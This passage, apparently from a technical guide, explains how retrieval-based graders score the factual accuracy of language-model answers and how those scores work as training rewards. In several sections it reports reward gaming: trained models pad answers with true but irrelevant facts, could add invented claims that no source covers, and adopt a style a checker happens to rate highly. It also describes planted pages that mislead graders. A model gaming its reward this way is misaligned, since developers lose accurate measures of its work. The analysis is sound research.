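uncertainty = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The uncertainty is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%. It is 0.67 when p is 60% and only 0.06 when p is 99% or 1%. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system keeps the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system keeps the second verdict. If not, the judge abstains and a person decides the case.

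To choose the thresholds, a developer runs the judge both ways on a calibration set, in this case usually 1,000 questions. For each possible pair of thresholds, a program counts the verdicts that would stand and how many of them are wrong. Suppose the developer wants at most 20% of verdicts to be wrong, and one pair gives 500 verdicts with 80 errors. The observed error rate is 16%, but the true rate could be higher because the sample might have been lucky. The program therefore calculates an upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound:

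upper limit = the highest error rate at which a sample with this few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring

With 80 errors in 500, the observed rate is 16% and the upper limit is about 19%, so this pair qualifies. With 90 errors, the observed rate would be 18% and the upper limit about 21%, so the pair would fail. Small samples need a wider margin. For 8 errors in 50, the observed rate is also 16%, but the upper limit is about 27%. Of the qualifying pairs, the program picks the one that keeps the most verdicts.

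Badshah and colleagues define coverage as the share of cases that receive a verdict. The table shows coverage for a cap of 20%, with Qwen3-8B as the judge.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, memory only | With search | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
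| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

Across all the judges and question sets, the average error rate stayed at or below the cap, but judges gave fewer verdicts under stricter caps. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with a cap of 5%, it gave verdicts on 12% of the TriviaQA cases and almost none of the cases in the other question sets.

Much of the gain must have come from the changed prompt rather than the search results. In one comparison, the researchers gave the judge the prompt meant for search results but left the results out. Coverage on HotpotQA was 57%, compared with 5% from memory and 74% with the results included.

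The number of searches saved varied widely. On TriviaQA, with the same 20% cap, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases without a search, and the smaller Qwen3-4B settled 9%. Qwen3-14B could have settled at least 84% from memory while staying within the cap. It searched more often because the program picks thresholds to maximize coverage, regardless of how many searches that takes. A developer who needs to limit searches could instead accept a few more abstentions.

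### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the overall error rate among the verdicts that stand is no higher than the cap. The error rate for some kinds of claims can still be higher. For example, a judge could meet a 20% cap and still be wrong about half the claims concerning obscure inventors, if it does well enough on everything else.

The calculation is strictly valid only for a pair of thresholds that the developer picked in advance. A program that tries many pairs is likely to find some that qualify by luck. Badshah and colleagues also give a corrected version, which divides the 5% risk by the number of pairs tried. With up to a million pairs, the correction cut coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers under a 20% cap. The researchers consider it much too cautious and used the simpler version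 for their main results.

The labels in the calibration set also have to be right. Another language model produced them by comparing answers with references, so the cap limits disagreement with that model. When the researchers also repeated their searches about three months later, many of the pages were different, but the error rates stayed below the caps.

The most important requirement for training is that new cases must come from the same source as the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the model being judged requires a new calibration. Reinforcement learning changes that model at every step and pushes it towards whatever answers the judge accepts.

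Suppose that, at calibration, 10% of the verdicts that stand concern answers citing an invented patent register. The judge is wrong about 70% of these and 10% of the rest, so the overall error rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%. If training teaches the model to cite the register in half of its answers, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, even though the judge and the thresholds have not changed. The judge's uncertainty scores would not reveal the increase.

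A developer could recalibrate regularly on fresh answers from the current model. This is affordable for short questions with stored answers, but for long biographies, checking 1,000 answers by hand at $4 each would cost $4,000 every time. The calibration also treats cases as independent, but claims from the same biography are often right or wrong together, so 1,000 claims from 30 biographies would give the developer less information than 1,000 claims each from a different biography.

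### Checking a random sample

A grader can also save money by checking only some of the claims. If a share e of all claims is wrong, a randomly chosen claim is right with probability 1 − e, and k independently chosen claims are all right with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance of catching at least one error is therefore:

chance of catching an error = 1 − (1 − e)^k

With an error rate of 10%, this gives:

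| Claims checked | Chance of catching at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 29 | 95% |

If only 1% of claims are wrong, a 90% chance of catching at least one error requires 230 checks. The formula slightly understates the chance for a single answer, because the grader does not pick the same claim twice. If three of an answer's 30 claims are wrong, checking ten gives a 72% chance of catching an error, compared with the formula's 65%. On average, though, it finds only one of the three. Spot checks therefore work well for measuring a model's reliability but poorly for correcting an individual answer.

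The formula also assumes that the grader recognizes every error it checks. EAVer accepted 36% of the unsupported claims in FaStFact-Bench. At that rate, the probability that ten checks catch an error would be 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.64)^10, or 48%.

Checking only a sample of claims greatly reduces searches but reduces model calls less. If VeriScore checked one claim in ten, its searches would fall from 23 to about two per answer, but it would still need 14 model calls to extract the claims unless it sampled sentences instead of claims.

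When spot checks determine a reward, the penalty for an error has to make up for all the errors that go unchecked. Suppose a claim earns g points unless the grader catches it as false, in which case it costs L points. Leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the grader checks a share q of the claims, then:

average reward for an invented claim = (1 − q) × g − q × L

This is negative only if:

L > g × (1 − q) ÷ q

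To discourage pure invention when the grader checks 10% of claims, the penalty must exceed 9 times the reward for a claim. If the grader checks only 1%, the penalty must exceed 99 times the reward. If it checks 10% but misses 36% of the errors it looks at, the minimum penalty rises from 9 to about 15 times the reward. Discouraging guesses takes a larger penalty because some guesses turn out to be right. If a perfect grader checks 10% of claims, the penalty must exceed 19 times the reward to discourage a guess with an even chance of being right.

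Penalties this large make the grader's mistakes more harmful. The audit of VeriScore found that only about 65% of its rejections were correct, so a developer would be wise to recheck a rejected claim before applying the penalty.

A large penalty may also fail because group relative policy optimization, described earlier, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks the penalty back to ordinary size. Suppose two of four answers contain an invented claim worth 1 point, the other two leave it out, and the grader has a 10% chance of checking each invented claim. In 81% of such groups, it checks neither claim, and the two inventing answers each receive an advantage of +1. When it catches only one of them and deducts 9 points, that answer's advantage is −1.72 and the other inventing answer's is +0.74. Averaged over all outcomes, an inventing answer has an advantage of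 +0.71, so training encourages invention. Raising the penalty from 9 points to 99 lowers the average only to +0.70.

The training method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* subtracts the group's mean but leaves out the division, so penalties keep their full size. A penalty of 9 points would then exactly cancel the average gain from inventing a claim, but inventing one would still score higher in the 81% of groups where the grader checked neither claim.

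## Claims that a search cannot settle

A grader that searches the web could not settle some claims, such as the one about Edda Thorsnes's fine, even with unlimited time and money. When a search fails, the right verdict depends on why it failed.

### Why searches fail

A web search could not settle any of these invented claims, each for a different reason.

| Claim | Obstacle | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|
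| The harbour office fined Thorsnes four kroner in March 1899. | The only record is an unscanned ledger. | Not covered |
| A fishing journal praised her crate in 1904. | The journal is in Norwegian and behind a paywall. | Not covered until someone reads it |
| The crate won its medal in 1905. | A newspaper gives 1905, the fair's catalogue 1906. | Conflicting evidence |
| She often dreamed of the open sea. | She told no one. | Not checkable |
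| A Bergen museum will exhibit the crate in 2030. | The date is still in the future. | Not checkable yet |
| The crate was important. | It is unclear to whom, or in what way. | Too vague to check |
| Fate led her to the invention. | No possible event would count against it. | Not a claim that evidence can test |

Someone could check the fine by visiting the archive, or the praise by paying for the journal and having it translated. Until then, "not covered" is a fair label because it describes the result of the search and leaves open whether the claim is true. Paywalls and dead links make a good deal of evidence unavailable. To build *AVeriTeC*, a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checking systems, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) started with 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers and had to discard 802 for these reasons.

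When sources disagree, a grader should first compare their quality. The fair's catalogue is probably more reliable than a newspaper, and far more reliable than a modern travel blog. If neither source is clearly better, the grader should mark the claim "conflicting evidence" and give full credit to an answer that mentions both years.

Claims about private experiences or the future can become checkable later. A diary that mentions someone's dreams might turn up, and in 2030 anyone can look at a museum's programme for that year. A grader can already check whether the museum has announced an exhibition for 2030, because that is an ordinary claim about the present.

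Vague claims need rewriting before it makes sense to search for evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) excluded 6.63% of the claims their annotators wrote for *FEVER*, an earlier collection, because they were too vague or ambiguous. One was "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which names a television series but gives no date or place.

The claim about fate fails a test that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s. Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, which means some possible observation would contradict it. If Thorsnes had never invented anything, one could say that fate had willed that too. The claim about the fine is laborious to check, but it is falsifiable because a complete ledger without her name would count against it. Popper used the test to separate science from other kinds of statement, so failing it does not make a statement false.

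Popper noted that evidence can confirm but not refute a claim that something exists, if the claim sets no limit on where or when. "Someone, somewhere, made a folding herring crate before Thorsnes" is such a claim. Finding one older crate would confirm it, but no search could rule it out. A grader could fairly mark it as supported or not covered, but not as contradicted.

### Support rules and contradiction rules

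Anyone who gives a single score has to decide how to count claims that the evidence doesn't cover. A support rule gives them no credit because it credits only claims that the evidence supports, while a contradiction rule credits every claim that the evidence doesn't contradict, including these.

Suppose an answer about Thorsnes makes ten claims. A search supports six, contradicts one and finds nothing on the other three. Of those three, the claim about the fine is true and the writer invented the other two. If the grader is right about the other seven, the answer has seven true claims, the six that the search supported and the one about the fine. The table also shows the result if the grader leaves out the three claims that the search didn't cover.

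| Answer | Support rule | Contradiction rule | Uncovered claims left out | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten claims | 6/10 = 60% | 9/10 = 90% | 6/7 = 86% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Without the contradicted claim | 6/9 = 67% | 9/9 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% | 7/9 = 78% |
| The ten claims and ten more uncovered inventions | 6/20 = 30% | 19/20 = 95% | 6/7 = 86% | 7/20 = 35% |

Deleting the contradicted claim improves the answer and raises every score. But the answer now scores 100% under the contradiction rule with two invented claims still in it, so the writer has no reason to remove them. Adding ten more invented claims to the original answer raises its score under this rule from 90% to 95%, while halving the share of claims that are true.

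The support rule discourages these inventions, but it discourages mentioning the fine just as much. A writer who spent a week in the archive and found the ledger entry could raise the score from 60% to 67% by leaving the fine out.

A developer could instead give partial credit for uncovered claims. If each one earns a third of a point, the ten-claim answer scores (6 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 10 = 70%. That score is correct only because a third of the uncovered claims are true. In training, a model could raise its score by replacing claims that a search might contradict with invented ones that no source covers, and fewer than a third of the uncovered claims would then be true.

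It is more informative to report both scores. If every verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" is right, then:

supported claims ÷ all claims ≤ share of true claims ≤ 1 − (contradicted claims ÷ all claims)

The share of true claims could be anywhere from 60% to 90% for the ten-claim answer, and from 55% to 97% for the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people compare with search results. This uncertainty could remain even if a grader labeled all 320 claims correctly.

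Most of the graders described so far use a support rule. Song and colleagues found that models did worse when asked for three labels instead of two. *FactBench* (2024), by contrast, reports that a grader that avoids a simple choice between "supported" and "unsupported" matched human judgments better than earlier graders did. Chen and colleagues define a correct response as one fully supported by evidence, but their training reward follows a contradiction rule.

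### Opinions, advice and vague praise

Opinions raise a similar problem. If a grader leaves them out of the count, a writer can raise the score by replacing doubtful facts with opinions. In the ten-claim answer, the writer could replace the four unsupported claims with empty compliments such as "Thorsnes was a true visionary". Factual precision would rise from 60% to 100%, even though the reader would lose a true fact about a fine. F1 at K would also rise, from 0.55 to 0.67 with a K of 12, because precision improves while the number of supported claims stays the same.

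A grader that counts opinions as errors penalizes useful advice. Someone planning a weekend in Bergen wants recommendations, but an answer with four supported facts and six sensible suggestions would score 40%.

In their paper on *FACTORY*, a set of questions for testing long answers, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 16% of the hard questions in *FactBench* contain words such as "best" and "top", which suggest a request for an opinion. One question asked which countries are strongest in the video game Civilization 5. Checkers often cannot find evidence for or against the opinions given in reply, so they mark them as inconclusive. This lowers a model's precision without showing that it got any facts wrong.

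VeriScore leaves out opinions and advice, so its score depends on where it draws the line between verifiable and unverifiable statements. Song and colleagues did not directly measure how well people agree on that line, because they never asked people to sort individual statements this way. They measured agreement on two related tasks with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. When three people chose between VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims, they all agreed on 99 of 120 texts, for a kappa of 0.77. When three people labelled claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, kappa was 0.73.

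Both values are high, but people can agree on which list is better and still disagree about individual claims in it. The later audit of VeriScore is more direct evidence, because its two researchers rejected 8% of the items as not being claims.

Song and colleagues call their definition a working one. VeriScore extracted the statement "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape", which no single search result is likely to confirm. It also extracted the claim that a 1968 karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm the title and the reputation, but showing that the title strengthened the reputation takes a historical argument. Dropping "solidified" would make the claim easier to check but would change what the writer said.

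### Tests on obscure subjects

The choice of rule matters most for obscure subjects, because searches are most likely to find nothing about them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time and a much smaller model was right 15% of the time. On the same questions, a small model that received a relevant Wikipedia passage beat GPT-3 without one.

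These models are long out of date, but the result shows that retrieval can make up for missing knowledge when a suitable record exists. Every question in PopQA has such a record, even those about the least popular subjects, because the researchers generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database.

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) chose about 7,900 subjects, such as people, companies and software, that users had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models each wrote a paragraph about every subject, and an automatic grader checked the claims against web pages. In a comparison of eight models, including two that could search the web while writing, all eight produced fewer error-free answers about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

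The models probably knew less about these subjects, but the grader may also have found less evidence. To see how often the grader was wrong, the researchers reviewed every claim it had marked as unsupported from three of the models on 50 subjects. Between 19% and 27% of these claims were not real mistakes. For GPT-4o, the grader failed to find the evidence for 11% of the claims and misread it for another 8%.

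The effect on GPT-4o's score is small. Its factual precision was 92.3%, so the grader marked 7.7% of its claims as unsupported. If 19% of those were correct, the corrected figure is about 93.8%. A model with much lower precision would gain more from the same correction. The figures are averages over all 50 subjects, so the grader's error rate could be higher for obscure ones. Reviewers presumably needed evidence to clear a claim, so a true claim with no accessible record would still have counted as a mistake.

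*FACTORY* uses longer, more specific questions. One is about the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in league and cup competitions. Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered using retrieved passages. People then searched online for evidence on a sample of 100 sentences per model, spending about 12 minutes on each sentence. Precision was about 60% on the hardest 421 questions, compared with over 90% on an older test called LongFact.

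Chen, Li and colleagues describe the remaining 40% of claims in one place as "not factual" and in another as claims that people could not find support for online. The checkers' work supports only the second description, since some of the unsupported claims may be true.

The way they picked the questions makes this more likely. They used an automatic grader to find questions on which models had low precision, and chose the hardest set from questions on which Claude and GPT models scored around 50%. A question can score low because models answer it badly or because correct answers are hard to confirm, and this selection favours both kinds. It also means the 60% does not describe how models perform on typical questions about obscure subjects.

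None of these tests includes someone like Thorsnes. *WildHallucinations* dropped subjects for which it found no usable web pages, *FACTORY* had people supply links to pages with at least minimal information on each question, and Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded training questions with fewer than three documents. These choices are reasonable because a researcher needs evidence to label a claim, but they leave the error rate unknown for people who appear only in an archive.

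### Labels for missing and conflicting evidence

Researchers who build collections of claims for testing fact-checking systems must decide how to label the unsettled ones. For *FEVER*, annotators wrote 185,445 claims by taking facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They used "not enough info" for the 26% of claims that were too general or too specific for anything in Wikipedia to settle.

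Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough info" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can have two nationalities. Evidence that she had been refused Canadian citizenship would be enough to refute the claim. But a page describing Kauai as a Hawaiian island does refute the claim that it is Fiji's largest island, because an island cannot belong to both Hawaii and Fiji.

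*AVeriTeC* has 4,568 claims that 50 professional organizations had checked, and adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". This label covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context. For example, "The crate won a medal" would be cherry-picking if every exhibitor at the fair received one. Of the claims, 27% are supported, 58% are refuted, 7% are conflicting or cherry-picked, and 8% lack enough evidence.

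Song and colleagues' sample of claims from language models had a much larger share of inconclusive claims than *AVeriTeC*, and very few contradicted ones. This is largely because journalists choose claims that they suspect are false and expect to be able to check. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also removed predictions, personal opinions, and claims on which annotators still disagreed after a second attempt. *AVeriTeC* is therefore a good sample of the claims that journalists check, but it contains few of the unsettled claims that are common in a chatbot's answers.

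Even after this filtering, the labels are hard to assign. When new annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, agreement (kappa) was 0.62 by one measure and 0.50 by another. Automatic systems also often choose the wrong label. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compared several systems on 500 of the claims. Without any evidence, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time, less often than if it had labelled every claim "refuted" (61%). InFact, which uses GPT-4o with a store of web articles, reached 72%, and the best system reached 75%.

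### False claims that no source contradicts

A false claim can be so new or strange that nobody has written anything to contradict it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, cite the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers investigated, no reliable source would have had a reason to state that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers traced the claim to the belief that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance from sharks, and showed that it was wrong.

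Glockner and colleagues examined how journalists refuted 100 false or misleading claims, and set aside 25 that involved manipulated images, scams or similar problems. For 20 of the remaining 75, the journalists found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 35, they found the reasoning or source behind the claim and showed that this did not justify the claim. Another 14 came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article. The journalists rejected five because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and one on the word of experts.

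A grader that looks only for direct contradictions could therefore miss 55 of the 75 claims, or 73%, and give them full credit. The count is probably too high, because the researchers recorded only the main strategy for each claim, and there may have been direct contradictions for some of the 55. The claims also came from only two websites, PolitiFact and Snopes.

The objection also applies to how researchers test graders. Once a fact-checker publishes an article about the sharks, a search will find it, so even a simple grader can get the verdict right. Glockner and colleagues found that models trained on one large collection had relied on such articles, which would not exist for a new claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later tried to avoid this by allowing only evidence that predated each claim. They largely succeeded, although about 6% of the answers in one part of their collection still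 came from fact-checking websites.

Tracing a claim to its source works less well when the claim comes from a language model. A journalist can ask a politician where a figure came from, or find the report the politician misquoted. If a model invented Thorsnes's fine, there may be no earlier document to find.

### Sources that disagree or copy each other

Evidence can be wrong as well as missing or incomplete, even in Wikipedia, which many graders rely on. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of facts and used a language model to help people look for contradictions. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. At that rate, if a biography made 30 independent claims, there would be a 63% chance that Wikipedia contradicted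 itself on at least one.

Contradictions also affect the tests. Semnani and colleagues found them in 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a successor to *FEVER*, and in 4.0% of those in AmbigQA, a set of questions. On these examples, a system can reach a verdict that differs from the official one just because it read a different page.

A model can also repeat a source accurately and still lose credit. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues reviewed 119 claims made by models with web search and marked as unsupported by their grader. In about 18% of these, web pages contradicted each other. For example, one page described the computer scientist Dongmei Zhang as an assistant managing director at Microsoft Research Asia, and another called her a deputy managing director. The pages may have dated from different years, so both could have been right when they appeared.

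When sources conflict, a grader has to decide which to trust. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, found that language models with search became less reliable when sources of differing credibility disagreed. Giving the models background information about the media outlets improved their verdicts. This approach is sensible for established newspapers, but it will help less with a small website that nobody has reviewed.

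Agreement between sources can mislead too. Suppose anyone writing about Thorsnes has a 10% chance of getting the year of the patent wrong. If three people look it up independently, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them copy the third, the chance is still 10%. A grader sees three matching search results in both cases, so it should find out where each page got its information before treating them as three pieces of evidence.

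### Machine-written and planted pages

Language models make copying easier to do and harder to trace. Suppose a chatbot invents a patent for Thorsnes, a blogger publishes the answer, and a grader later finds the blog post, which appears to support the invention. A grader could avoid this by accepting only pages older than the answer, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues did for *AVeriTeC*. But that would not exclude a page based on an earlier model's answer, and a newer model may well repeat the mistake.

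Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how machine-written pages affect search results in a controlled experiment. In one test, they added polished articles of the kind companies write to rank highly in search engines. When such articles made up 67% of the available pages, they made up over 80% of the search results. Answers based on these results stayed about as accurate as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the change. The 67% was part of the experiment and is not an estimate for the real web.

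In another test, the researchers planted harmful content. BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by how well their words match the query, let through about 19% of it. Rankers based on language models let through less, but they add computation to each search.

These experiments do not show how often a planted page would change a grader's verdict on a claim. The risk is probably greatest for obscure subjects, because fewer accurate pages exist to contradict a false one. If someone published a convincing page about Thorsnes's made-up patent, that page might be the only search result, and a support rule would then give the false claim full credit.

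## Using evidence-checked scores to train a model

Several teams have trained language models using scores from retrieval-based graders, even though these graders make mistakes. In the main experiments, the models wrote without a search tool, so training could do little to supply missing facts. It mostly changed which claims the models included.

### Training on pairs of answers

The earlier methods worked offline, which means that developers collected and graded the answers before training began. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) list several in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, including FactAlign, a 2024 method that uses retrieved evidence to decide which answers a model should prefer. A common way to train on such preferences is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the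 rejected one, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × (rise of preferred answer − rise of rejected answer))

An answer's rise is the increase in the logarithm of its probability since training began. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At first both rises are 0, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's rise increases relative to the other answer's.

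Researchers at Meta tested this approach on Llama-3.1-8B in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first trained the model to imitate the most factually precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. For DPO, they paired the answers with the largest gap in precision, but only if their lengths differed by no more than 10%. Removing false statements shortens an answer, so without this condition the preferred answers would usually have been shorter, and the model would have learned to be brief.

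Average precision on six test sets rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 25.7. But GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### A reward with three parts

The team then trained the model online, so that the grader scored answers the model had just written. The model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and each answer earned this reward:

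reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of extracted claims, both counted by the faster version of VeriScore described earlier. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less than the one before. R is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one it generated itself, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original Llama-3.1-8B. It has no sources and cannot reliably catch invented facts, but it can detect when an answer strays from the question. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

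The paragraph about Edda Thorsnes's herring crate has six supported claims out of nine. If λ is 0.01, μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers the paragraph, its reward is 6/10 + 0.01 × 1.95 + 0.1 = 0.72.

The researchers trained separate models with different parts of the reward:

| Parts of the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
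| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The model the researchers present as their main result had 68.1% precision and used no detail term. DPO achieved almost the same precision, so the main benefit of online training was that the answers stayed useful.

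### Correct but irrelevant

The model trained on precision and detail is the best in the table on facts alone. It had the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers read some of the answers and found that the model had inflated both numbers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

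An early version of the model showed the same behaviour in a more extreme form. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost no information about Wildes.

A little algebra shows why a precision reward encourages this. Suppose a model adds one claim that has a probability p of being supported. The first term of the reward rises on average if:

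(F + p) ÷ (T + 2) > F ÷ (T + 1), which simplifies to p > F ÷ (T + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above the answer's current average, which is 60% for the Thorsnes paragraph. Even a model with no more information about Thorsnes can raise the score by adding that Bergen is a port, that herring is a fish and that patents protect inventions. The detail term raises the score slightly further for each such claim.

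The relevance term discourages padding because a padded answer may lose the comparison and, with it, 0.1 of reward, as much as it would lose from a ten-point drop in precision. But the reward for additional claims has to stay small relative to the relevance term. With λ at 0.1, going from 24 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.06, more than half the value of the relevance term. At that setting, the win rate fell below 50% again.

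Some padding may have survived even in the main model. Its largest gain came on the hardest questions in *FACTORY*, where precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2. These questions are very specific, and the model could not look anything up. It may have learned to recall more facts from its earlier training, or to pad its answers with safer background facts. GPT-4o preferred its answers to these questions 47.1% of the time, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

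### No reward for an answer with an error

Chen and colleagues graded each answer as a whole, which removed the incentive to pad it. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. Adding twenty safe claims to an answer with one error would raise its precision, but its reward would still be 0.

The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Before training, the researchers used an existing answer to each prompt as a search query and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a program picked the eight stored passages that best matched the model's new answer. Qwen3-32B then checked the answer against all eight passages at once for contradictions, without splitting it into claims. This saves time, but the stored pages mostly cover what the earlier answer discussed. If the new answer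 makes a false claim about something else, the passages may not contradict it.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers to general requests, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitating the most precise answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
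| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Judge without sources as reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on ratings from the judge without sources made long answers less accurate. On biographies, the share of incorrect claims rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

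Binary RAR and VeriScore were close on long answers from this model, but the gap was larger on the smaller Qwen3-4B (37.7% against 46.9%). The difference in AlpacaEval scores is more striking. The VeriScore-trained model had drifted towards vague, high-level statements that were hard to get wrong. The comparison may be unfair to Meta's method, though, because Chen and colleagues' description of their VeriScore reward omits the relevance term that had solved much of this problem.

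They also tried three rewards between the two. One gave full credit to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, another was the share of the answer's claims that no document contradicted, and the third was the checker's rating of the answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. All three did worse than Binary RAR. With the second reward, the model again added true but less relevant statements. With the third, it adopted a style that happened to get higher ratings from the checker.

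### Shorter answers

A binary reward instead encourages a model to make fewer claims, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being contradicted, an answer earns the reward 59% of the time with 5 claims, 25% with 13 and 4% with 30.

After training, the biographies were shorter and contained about 16 fewer incorrect claims on average. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

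This good result depended on a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Training maximizes:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the trained model's answers have become than they were under the original model. In a separate test with β set to 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

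The safe value seems to vary, since 0.001 is also the setting they list for the successful run with Qwen3-8B. They also stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, which may have helped in that run. They used the same tests to show that the model had kept its general abilities. The VeriScore-trained model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either this rule did not apply to it or the whole drop occurred before the next check.

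Binary RAR follows a contradiction rule, so it does not penalize invented claims that no document covers. Training on many prompts with little evidence could therefore teach a model to invent claims about obscure subjects. The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not show whether this would happen, because it left out prompts with fewer than three documents.

### When "I don't know" should pay

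On short questions, the model trained with Binary RAR learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, the collection with many obscure subjects, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science. The reported rates imply these results for 1,000 PopQA questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
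| After training | 180 | 268 | 552 |

After training, the model gave 444 fewer wrong answers and only 24 fewer correct ones. Training had not erased the facts from the model. When the researchers prompted it to give its best guess every time, its accuracy was 20.6%, slightly higher than the 20.2% before training.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how a test or a reward scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", so a model trained on such scores learns to always guess.

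Kalai and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025. The question states a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

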